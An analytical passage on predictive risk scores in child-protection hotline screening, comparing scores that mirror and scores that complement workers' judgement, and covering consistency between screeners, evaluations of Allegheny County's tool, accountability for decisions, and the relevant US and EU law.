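The existing studies are too few and too different to show which feature matters most. A county with enough reports could learn more by randomly assigning teams to receive a complementary score, a mirroring score, or a one-page summary of the family's history with no score. If the summary worked as well as the complementary score, the benefit in Colorado probably came from making the history easier to read. If the mirroring score worked as well, the benefit probably came from more consistent judgement.

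## What each design does to consistency between workers

More consistent judgement would be worth having even if it never prevented an injury. A family cannot take its case to another hotline, and the screener can send an investigator the parents did not ask for. If callers report two families in the same circumstances on the same morning, and only one gets a visit because of who picked up the phone, the county cannot justify the difference to either family. At least one of the two decisions is probably also a mistake.

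The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described this problem when it introduced its tool. Staff might consider a father's recent criminal record in one child's case and ignore the same kind of record in another's. Administrators listed "a more uniform screening practice" among their goals.

Consistency between workers means any two screeners would reach the same decision on the same report, while consistency over time means the office would decide that report the same way in March and in November. A rule can provide one without the other. In September 2019, a report about an only child aged eight with a score of 10 came to Allegheny's screeners with no recommendation. From October, the low-risk protocol screened out such a report by default, whichever screener was on duty.

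An office can also be consistently wrong. If every screener dismisses every report about a teenager, they are treating like cases alike, but neglected teenagers get no help from the office.

### When a shared score pulls workers apart

Suppose a worker combines her own view with the score like this:

final judgement = (1 − *w*) × own judgement + *w* × score

The weight *w* that a screener gives the score runs from 0, if she ignores it, to 1, if she adopts it. Two screeners might rate the same report 8 and 12 on a 20-point scale when the score is 10. If both give the score half the weight, they end at 9 and 11, so the gap halves. It would also halve if the score were 18 (they would end at 13 and 15), or if the software had shown both of them the same random number. Any shared number brings workers' ratings closer together if they all give it the same weight above 0, so an increase in consistency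 is not evidence that a score is good.

Screeners who initially agree can end up disagreeing if they give a complementary score different weights. Suppose two screeners both rate a report 10 and the score is 18. If one gives the score half the weight and the other ignores it, the first moves to 14 while the second stays at 10. A mirroring score would have been about 10, so both would have stayed near 10 whatever weight each gave it.

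The same reasoning extends to a whole office. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the screeners' own ratings of a report, *m* the average weight they give the score, *u* the standard deviation of those weights, and *d* the distance between the score and the screeners' average rating. If the weights are unrelated to the ratings, then

variance of final judgements = [(1 − *m*)² + *u*²] × *σ*² + *u*² × *d*²

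The last term is the inconsistency that uneven use of the score creates. It is zero if everyone gives the score the same weight (*u* = 0) or if the score matches the office's average view (*d* = 0). The table compares two offices that give the score the same average weight, with *σ* = 2. The figures are the standard deviations of the final judgements, which would be 2.00 without a score.

| Distance between score and average rating | Half the screeners use *w* = 0.5, half ignore the score | All screeners use *w* = 0.25 |
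|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.55 | 1.50 |

In the divided office, the score makes screeners less consistent once it is more than about 4.9 points from their average view. A complementary score will differ from that view by that much on some of the reports where it has the most to add. An average over all reports can hide this effect. If the score matches the office's view on nine reports in ten and differs by 8 points on the tenth, the typical spread still falls from 2 to about 1.7.

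The advantage of a mirroring score depends on whom it mirrors. A model of the whole office's decisions pulls everyone towards the middle. A separate model of each screener, as in judgmental bootstrapping, would make her more consistent with herself but would not bring the 8 and the 12 closer together.

### What Allegheny's evaluators found

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince carried out the county's first impact evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). They expected screeners to vary less with the tool, because a report has the same score whoever opens it. They compared 11 screeners who had each handled at least 350 reports both before and after the tool arrived, and adjusted for differences in the families. The standard deviation of the screeners' screen-in rates fell from 3.97 to 3.52 percentage points, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.673).

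Eleven people are too few for this kind of test. In an ordinary comparison of two variances, the spread would have had to fall to about 2.1 points, nearly half its original size, for the drop to be statistically significant. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge that consistency was the outcome they had the least statistical power to study.

The evaluators also measured how often each screener's decisions seemed right afterwards. A decision to investigate counted as right if the county took further action or somebody reported the child again within two months. According to the evaluation's text, differences between screeners narrowed on this measure, but in its table the standard deviation rises from 2.22 to 3.06 points. A decision to screen out a report counted as right if the child went two months without another report, and the spread on that measure rose from 1.43 to 2.09. Neither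 increase was significant.

The comparison is also harder to interpret because, judging by the published figures, a screener's screen-in rate before the tool had almost no correlation (about 0.07) with her rate afterwards. One likely reason is that the screeners' job changed from gathering information for supervisors, who made the decision, to making a recommendation that supervisors could approve or change. The earlier rates may therefore describe the supervisors more than the screeners.

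The county thinks this change may have cancelled any benefit from the score, because it gave more people a say in each decision. The county had listed two conflicting goals: to make practice uniform and to "increase the number of people making call-screening decisions."

Screeners also differed in how much they used the score. Hornby Zeller Associates, which evaluated the tool's introduction for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, surveyed 16 screeners two months after the launch. Seven said the score informed their recommendation every time or almost every time, four said occasionally, and five said almost never or never. In a second survey of 18 screeners some months later, seven said they used it always or mostly, and five said rarely or never. Three of those who did not use it said they had formed their recommendation before they ran the tool.

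This is close to the divided office in the table, although the survey recorded how often people used the score, not how much weight they gave it. Lack of training doesn't seem to explain the division, since 17 of the 18 in the second survey said they understood how the score should inform their decisions.

### Senior and junior screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied a larger dataset of 28,736 Allegheny reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided the 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had worked at the hotline before it adopted the tool, the 16 junior screeners started afterwards, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff. The average displayed score was almost the same in each group.

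Senior screeners sent more reports to investigation than junior screeners did at the same score. In a regression that held the allegations, the family's make-up and the supervisor constant, the gap was almost 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and about 4 points at a score of 20. The gap narrowed because junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. The share of reports they sent to investigation rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each extra point of score, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

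The two groups responded to the score differently, but the difference brought them closer together on high-scoring reports because the junior screeners started from a lower rate and rose faster. Uneven use of a score can therefore narrow a gap as well as widen it, a possibility that the simple example with two screeners at 10 leaves out.

The temporary staff followed the score about as loosely as the senior screeners, so inexperience alone does not explain who follows it. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior screeners may trust their own judgement more, while temporary staff may use the tool too seldom to rely on it, but they could not test this. Differences between cases may also explain part of the gap in screen-in rates. Supervisors said that they sometimes gave complex reports, which do not necessarily have high scores, to experienced people.

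The study doesn't show which group made better decisions. If senior screeners depart from the score because they know more, an office will look more consistent as they retire, but it will lose their knowledge. An agency that tracks only the variation between workers could mistake the change for progress.

The harm from uneven use is clearer in courts. Albright studied bail hearings in Kentucky, where racial gaps grew after judges began to see a risk score. The recommended default for low-risk defendants was release. Cheng and Chouldechova note that judges in whiter counties were more receptive to this default than judges in counties with more Black residents.

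### Defaults, discussion and a fixed weight

The most direct remedy is to stop workers from choosing the weight themselves, at least for some cases. A default for every report above a threshold is meant to set *w* to 1 for all workers. The default in Allegheny's first version did this only weakly. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff sent 61% of the "mandatory" reports to investigation, compared with 47% of those in the next band down, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

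The default didn't remove differences between groups of screeners either. Among mandatory reports with a correctly displayed score, Cheng and Chouldechova estimate that those handled by junior screeners went to investigation about 11 points less often than those handled by senior screeners. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the real gap could be close to zero.

The later high-risk protocol seems to have been stronger, since screeners sent 82% of high-risk reports to investigation after late 2019, up from 51% before the tool. If screeners investigate 82% of such reports on average, two screeners chosen at random can disagree about at most 30% of them (2 × 0.82 × 0.18), compared with at most 50% when the average is 51%. High-risk families therefore probably get more uniform treatment than they used to, though these figures do not compare individual screeners.

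A threshold also treats nearly identical families differently. Reports that score 17 and 18 may differ by one old referral, but only the report that scores 18 has a default. Screeners will be consistent with one another on both reports, but the two families could still fairly complain about the difference in treatment.

Discussion reduces the other source of variation, the spread in workers' own ratings. If five screeners with a standard deviation of 2 rated a report independently and averaged their ratings, the standard deviation between such groups would be 0.89. That is slightly lower than the 1.00 for individual screeners who each gave the risk score half the weight. Real meetings reduce the spread less, because people in the same office share opinions and the first confident speaker can sway the rest. A hotline also can't assemble five people for every call.

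An agency could require a discussion only when the score and the screener's first rating are far apart, since uneven use of the score does the most damage in those reports. But discussion leads screeners to give the score more similar weight only if they share some idea of what should count against it. The Douglas County teams discussed every referral and mostly explained surprising scores away. They did this fairly consistently and got little from the tool.

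A third possibility is for the software to do the weighting. The screener would enter her rating, and the program would combine it with the score using a published formula that is the same for everyone. The two screeners who both said 10 would then both see 14. An agency could use a complementary score this way without losing consistency, provided that screeners did not adjust the result afterwards. The agency would still need evidence about how much weight the score deserves, and a poorly chosen weight would affect every family.

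### The same mistake every time

That last risk underlies a general objection to uniform rules. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites Creel and Hellman's argument that when many decision-makers rely on similar algorithms, the resulting "systemic exclusion" is unfair to the people affected, even if overall accuracy is high. One employer's odd prejudice against an applicant does limited harm because she can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses screening software with that same prejudice, she will face it wherever she applies.

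Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one of them alone. Suppose two employers each overlook a strong applicant 30% of the time, independently, so that both overlook her 9% of the time. If they switch to a shared algorithm that overlooks her 20% of the time, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but her chance of getting no offer rises from 9% to 20%.

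The situation is similar when two callers report the same child in different months. A second screener may notice what the first missed, but if both apply one strict rule, the second report may be screened out for the same reason as the first. A mirroring score is especially prone to this because it preserves whatever the whole office tends to overlook and discourages the occasional screener who would have noticed. A complementary score misses different things, and screeners can catch some of its mistakes as long as they haven't all deferred to it.

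Allegheny's software fault shows the value of that independence. The tool would have shown the same wrong score, usually too low, to any screener who handled the report, but the files were still correct. On reports without a default, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior, junior and temporary screeners all compensated to a similar extent for scores that were too low.

The fault also shows why families with the same score may not be similar cases. Between December 2016 and July 2018, screeners investigated reports about Black children at a rate 3.5 percentage points higher than reports about white children with the same displayed score. The fault had exaggerated white children's scores more often, and when Cheng and Chouldechova allowed for this, the difference fell to 0.2 percentage points. An auditor who relied on the displayed scores would have concluded that screeners were treating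 families with the same risk differently.

One reply to Creel and Hellman is that an error in a shared rule is easier to correct, because a programmer can repair one formula faster than 76 people can change their habits. This applies only once somebody has found the error. In Allegheny, nobody did until two and a half years after the launch, perhaps partly because everyone saw the same mistake, so no disagreement drew attention to it.

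Another reply is that the objection fits employers better than hotlines. *Algorithmic Pluralism* treats the worry about shared algorithms as a worry about severe bottlenecks, points that people must pass to reach something important. A county hotline is a bottleneck with or without a score. A rejected job applicant can try a second employer, but families never had a choice of hotlines, and luck in which worker answered was a poor substitute. The objection is stronger if many counties buy similar models, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* notes that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own.

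The hardest question is whether variety reduces the harm or only moves it to other people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) explains that Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that a system is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it. People whom a shared algorithm always excludes could reasonably reject it if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce such exclusion without just shifting it to another group. Random variation between hotline screeners only partly passes this test. It makes the office less likely to miss the same child repeatedly, but it also causes the office to miss some children on the first report whom a better rule would have caught.

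A county can get some of the benefit without leaving first decisions to luck. It could apply its rule uniformly to first reports. If somebody reports a family again after a screen-out, the county could give the file to a different screener, who would record her own view before seeing the score. Every family would face the same procedure, and the second screener could still notice what the rule had missed.

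## Who answers for the decision under each design

Suppose the second screener also sends nobody, and the child is badly hurt a month later. Relatives, a journalist and perhaps a judge will ask who decided and why. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. A widely used definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens includes an actor, a forum that the actor answers to, the relationship between them, the account itself and the possible consequences. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) adopts an expanded form of this definition.

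At a hotline, the screener answers to a supervisor who can discipline her, the county answers to courts and voters, and the developers answer to the county, which can end their contract. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish this accountability from responsibility, which is the obligation to carry out a task properly. A manager can usually delegate the task but must still answer for how well it is done.

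They also point out that employees who use decision software seldom choose it, yet still answer for the decisions they make with it. In their view, a person can be responsible for using a system only if she knows enough to understand and question it. A screener can more easily meet this condition with a simple model that copies her office's practice than with one that weighs 126 variables.

### The four cases

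In a hypothetical case, a neighbour reports that a two-year-old is often alone in a flat at night. The screener forms a view, sees a score and decides. In one county the score mirrors the office's past decisions, while in another it complements her judgement with jail, court and health records that she has not read. The table's entries on blame are informed guesses.

| What happens | Mirroring: who can give reasons | Mirroring: who is likely to be blamed | Complementary: who can give reasons | Complementary: who is likely to be blamed |
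|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker and score agree and are right | The worker | Nobody | The worker, for her own view | Nobody |
| They agree and are wrong | The worker, though her reasons may contain the office's error | Nobody in particular | The worker for her view, the developers for the score | The agency and the developers |
| They disagree and the worker prevails | The worker, if she can say what makes this case unusual | The worker, if she is wrong | The worker, though she may not know why the score differs | The worker, if she is wrong |
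| They disagree and the score prevails | The worker, by pointing to usual practice | The office, if the decision is wrong | Perhaps nobody who dealt with the family | The worker, because she could have overridden it |

A decision needs reasons even when it is correct. If an investigator knocks on the mother's door, the mother can fairly ask why. Under either design, the screener can answer based on what the neighbour said.

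The designs differ more when both the screener and the score are wrong. Suppose she screens the report out because she thinks neighbours exaggerate. A mirroring score will be low if her colleagues have long thought the same. If the county then tells an inquiry that two checks cleared the report, the second adds almost nothing to its defence, because the checks were not independent. The managers who let that belief about neighbours go untested should answer for the mistake. With a complementary score, the agreement is a better defence, because two bodies of evidence supported the same decision. But only the developers can explain the score, and probably only in general terms.

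If the screener overrides a score of 19 and the child is hurt, the file will contain what looks like a warning. That record helps an inquiry but exposes her to blame. Suppose screeners override 100 high scores for good reasons, and each child still has a 10% chance of serious harm. About ten overrides will look like mistakes, and nobody will hold an inquiry into the other ninety. A screener who investigates despite a low score runs much less risk, because the burden of a needless visit falls on the family. Fear of blame could therefore lead staff to follow high scores and ignore low ones. In Colorado, though, teams investigated about 30% of cases overall, with or without the score.

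A screener who overrides a mirroring score has to explain why she treated a report differently from others like it. She can answer with a fact, such as a neighbour ringing back to say the grandmother sleeps in the flat. With a complementary score, she may have to explain why she overrode a prediction based on records she never saw.

Suppose the screener thought the report was trivial but sent an investigator because the score was 19. If the mother asks why, the screener can say only that the score was high. If the visit was a mistake, the county can point out that the screener was free to ignore the score. With a mirroring score, the screener could say that the office normally investigates reports like this one and that she saw no reason to make an exception. That is a respectable reason, even if the office's practice is wrong.

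A default rule changes who should answer for the decision. When an agency sends an investigator under a high-risk protocol, the managers who chose the threshold made most of the decision and are much better placed than the screener to defend it.

### Machine second opinions in medicine

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, consider whether diagnostic software could replace the second doctor whom hospitals consult on difficult cases. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons. One may persuade the other, or both may realise that they need another test. A doctor cannot exchange reasons with the software. If she adjusts its settings until the result looks sensible, she is only confirming her own opinion. Otherwise, she must either adopt a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject one without being able to say where it went wrong. Kempt and Nagel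 conclude that the burden of proof shifts to her.

They think a good track record does not remove the problem. They imagine a doctor whose trusted colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it with him. They would not let the doctor simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

One proposed solution is a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must consult another doctor if the software contradicts her initial diagnosis, but need do nothing more if it confirms it.

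At a hotline, the rule would send a report to a second screener whenever the score and the first screener disagreed. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, a score that shared most of the screener's mistakes disagreed with her 40 times, and one that made mostly different mistakes disagreed 260 times. The rule would therefore require the fewest second reviews when the score was least useful as a check.

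Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justification too. Two doctors may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and they find this out only by talking. A doctor who cannot learn why the software's output matches her diagnosis cannot tell whether it supports that diagnosis. The rule would then require a second doctor in every case, and diagnosis would take longer than it did before doctors used the software. Jongsma and Sand see this as a possible reason to reject the rule.

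Their objection is strongest against a mirroring score, which will usually agree with the screener whether she is right or wrong. It is weaker against a complementary score with a known record. In the earlier example of a score built from records the screener had never seen, a report that alarmed her had a 46% chance of warranting a visit. If the score was also high, the chance was 72%. The agreement is evidence, even if nobody can explain it. It shows an inquiry that the decision was reasonable, but the mother still doesn't learn from it what about her family justified the visit.

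It also matters whether the person or the software judges the case first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge that a doctor might look at the software's diagnosis first and then make her own fit it. They think better design and professional ethics can prevent this. Allegheny's rule that screeners enter their own ratings first is a partial safeguard of this kind.

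Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that any general rule can settle such conflicts. They describe a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A hypothetical system, assumed to be well tested, recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient. If the doctor defers to the system, she may neglect what the patient has told her about earlier bad experiences with the drugs. If she overrules it, she could lose useful information. Consulting a second doctor takes time the patient may not have, and that doctor might recommend a third treatment. The first doctor could instead respond to the disagreement by choosing a shorter course of the drugs.

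A screener has fewer intermediate options, but she could phone the child's nursery before she decides, or ask for a less intrusive assessment. Either would give her a reason of her own for what she does next, which she could explain to the family and her supervisor.

### The worker as a crumple zone

The medical debate rests on the assumption that someone has chosen a good tool. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks that attention to the person at the end of the process distracts from that choice. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight that he examined, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

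Green argues that people are generally poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes, partly because of automation bias, and often override it in ways that make decisions worse. Green also argues that the promise of human oversight makes weak tools seem safe and shifts blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who use them. An agency can promote a tool as more accurate than its workers, then answer critics by saying that the workers have the final say. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm's precision but also described it as a mere "second opinion". Allegheny County said that its tool would have few if any unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion.

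The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a partly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and its owners, even if she had little control over what happened.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the officers could still have investigated more carefully. A person in a crumple zone can share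 the blame, but her presence there may also let others escape it.

Complacency makes it harder for workers to do what the agency expects. Studies of pilots, drivers and plant operators suggest that people check a machine least carefully when it is right almost all the time. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which participants used software to diagnose faults. The software worked well for a while, then began to give some bad advice, and every participant checked it less thoroughly than they should have.

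A mirroring score could make a screener complacent even if it is inaccurate. It nearly always matches her own view, so it will seem reliable to her, and she gets no warning when both are wrong. A complementary score differs from her view more often, which gives her more reason to stay alert, at least until she stops taking it seriously. Under either design, she is probably more attentive if she has to reach her own judgement than if she only approves or rejects a result.

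There are good replies to Green. Allegheny's screeners investigated many children whose displayed scores were wrongly low, and he acknowledges this as an exception to the general pattern. In the Colorado trial, which appeared after his article, children suffered less harm when workers had a score. Much of his evidence shows that people override algorithms badly, but an agency also needs to know whether people decide better with the algorithm than without it. A screener can also correct an injustice to one family the same afternoon, while a review of the whole system might take a year.

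These replies affect Green's first criticism more than his second. Even if screeners catch many errors, they did not choose what the model predicts or who has to work with it. Green would require an agency to justify the tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. He still wants algorithms to be supervised, but he wants the people who adopt them to answer separately for that decision.

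Requiring managers to justify the score they buy would be useful under both designs, but the justifications would differ. Managers who buy a mirroring score would have to defend the past decisions it copies, while those who buy a complementary score would have to defend its target, its data and what they expect a worker to do when she cannot explain the score.

### The ethical review in Allegheny

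Allegheny County commissioned a justification of this kind before the launch. Two outside academics, Tim Dare from Auckland and Eileen Gambrill from Berkeley, reviewed the ethics of the tool. The county's Department of Human Services published their review with its own response in March 2017.

Dare and Gambrill concluded that the tool was ethically appropriate if the county followed their recommendations. They argued that it should be compared with the decisions screeners already made, which also contained errors and racial disparities. They thought the tool would be more accurate and easier to audit. They saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure" and found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using it.

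There is at least one such argument, since their conclusion follows only if the score predicts what the screener ought to be judging.

Their discussion of consent bears on the choice between the two designs. Families had not agreed to let the county use their records in this way. Dare and Gambrill thought the use was still legitimate, partly because somebody had already reported a concern and partly because a diligent screener could have looked up the same information. They noted that the second reason depends on how much of the information screeners could in fact have looked up. The county replied that the tool used only data that screeners could already access.

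So although overlap reduces what a score can add, it also made this score easier to justify. A complementary score needs a separate justification if it gives workers records they had no right to open, but not if it summarises records they were allowed to open and had no time to read.

The reviewers were also less worried about racial disparities in the data than they would have been in policing. If police stop young black men because of past stops, the result may be more punishment, whereas a high score at the hotline leads to a closer look at the family and perhaps to help. This distinction is fair, but it understates the harm an investigation can do. Some investigations end in the removal of a child, and the reviewers themselves warned against minimising the burden on parents.

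They recommended that professionals be free to judge how to respond to a score, that only trained staff who need the score see it, and that the training cover false alarms and confirmation bias. They also said the county must not treat the tool as an opportunity to cut child protection staff or funding.

The county adopted much of this. It gave staff three hours of training and hired two outside organisations to evaluate the tool. Its official policy was that the score should "never override the workers' clinical judgment".

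The policy that a screener's judgement always takes priority is hard to reconcile with the county's position that it would be unethical not to use the most accurate prediction. A screener who ignored the score would seem to have followed the policy and still be at fault. The "mandatory" screen-in in the tool's first version added to the confusion. The county's rules could have led a screener to opposite conclusions about what she would have to answer for.

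### What the law requires

The best-known American case on risk scores raises the same difficulty. As *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) recounts, Michael Vang fired a shotgun from a stolen car into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013. Eric Loomis was later convicted of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, two lesser offences connected with the shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and referred to his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts re-offending. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not check how the secret formula worked and that he had a right to an individual sentence.

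In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It allowed judges to consider a score as long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. It was reassured that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can serve its purpose of improving sentencing only by changing some sentences.

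The ruling favours scores that duplicate the judge, at least in theory. A judge who wants a sentence to survive an appeal has a reason to write that the score made no difference. If a complementary score changed her mind, she has an incentive to hide the effect that justified buying it. A duplicating score is easier to defend this way, but it too is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, for example when the judge is tired and departs from her usual practice.

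European law gives more weight to a score's influence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Having a human sign the decision does not always avoid this rule. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA, whose information about a woman had led a lender to refuse her a loan. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to grant a contract.

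The case concerned private companies, but Article 22 also covers public bodies. They can use one of its exceptions if a law authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected. By the court's reasoning, a complementary score that changes many decisions carries more legal risk than a mirroring score that changes few.

Workers will agree with a good mirroring score nearly all the time, even if they would have made the same decisions without it. Green reports that several guidance documents treat very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is automated in practice, so an agency using such a score could wrongly appear to have automated its decisions. To show otherwise, the agency would need a record of what workers had decided before they saw the score.

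Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Many of the scores that agencies buy now will still be in use then.

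Pozzi and colleagues object that rules of this kind leave the user to work out when she should override the score. The power to override is also more useful to a screener who can see why a score is high. She can compare a mirroring score with practice she knows. For a complementary score, the agency would have to show her which records raised it, or she would have no good basis for overriding it.

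### Reasons for overrides, and for agreement

Many agencies ask workers to justify an override in writing, and some also require a supervisor's approval. The rule makes the worker pause, gives an inquiry a record to examine and can show developers what their model lacks. Green mentions Allegheny's version among the measures that researchers had not yet evaluated in 2022.

The obvious drawback is that the rule makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool was right, she may also be liable for the delay. Accepting its result would spare her all this, but the patient might have a needless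 biopsy.

A screener with a queue of calls is under similar pressure. Under a mirroring score, the extra paperwork would push her towards the office's usual practice. That helps if she was about to make a careless mistake, but does harm if she had heard something worrying in the caller's voice. Under a complementary score, the paperwork would push her towards a conclusion she does not understand. Allegheny's supervisors frequently override both protocols despite the requirement, but nobody knows how much more often they would do so without it.

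The rule also directs scrutiny to the wrong cases if the score mostly duplicates the worker's judgment. In the example with 1,000 reports, the screener alone made 200 mistakes. One score shared 60 of them and the other shared 170. Suppose she always keeps her own view and has to give reasons only when it conflicts with the score. She would have to explain 140 of her mistakes with the first score but only 30 with the second, and the other 170 would be recorded as agreements with no explanation.

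Jongsma and Sand therefore have a point about hotlines, whether or not it holds in medicine. Instead of getting a full second opinion on every report, an agency could address their concern by having another screener review one agreement in ten, chosen at random, without seeing the score or the first decision. With the second score, that would mean 96 reviews, including on average 17 of the 170 shared mistakes. The reviewer would miss some of these, especially if she shares her colleagues' mistaken beliefs, so a county with a mirroring score might do better to borrow reviewers from elsewhere.

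Another option is to ask for reasons before the score appears. The screener would write a sentence or two on every report, such as "child alone at night, caller has seen it three times", and then run the tool. If this took two minutes per report, it would add about 33 hours per 1,000 reports. Writing first would give every decision a reason that did not come from the score, and would remove the penalty for disagreeing with the score. It might also make the screener more stubborn, since people don't like to contradict what they have just written.

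After seeing the score, the official would add a note only if she changed her mind or went against a default. On a useful form, she would give a specific fact about the family, not a general complaint about the score. If she changed her mind because of an old jail record, she could name the record and the family could dispute it. If she changed her mind only because the score was high, she should be able to write that. The file should then name the manager who approved the score for that purpose, so the family's question goes to someone who can answer it.
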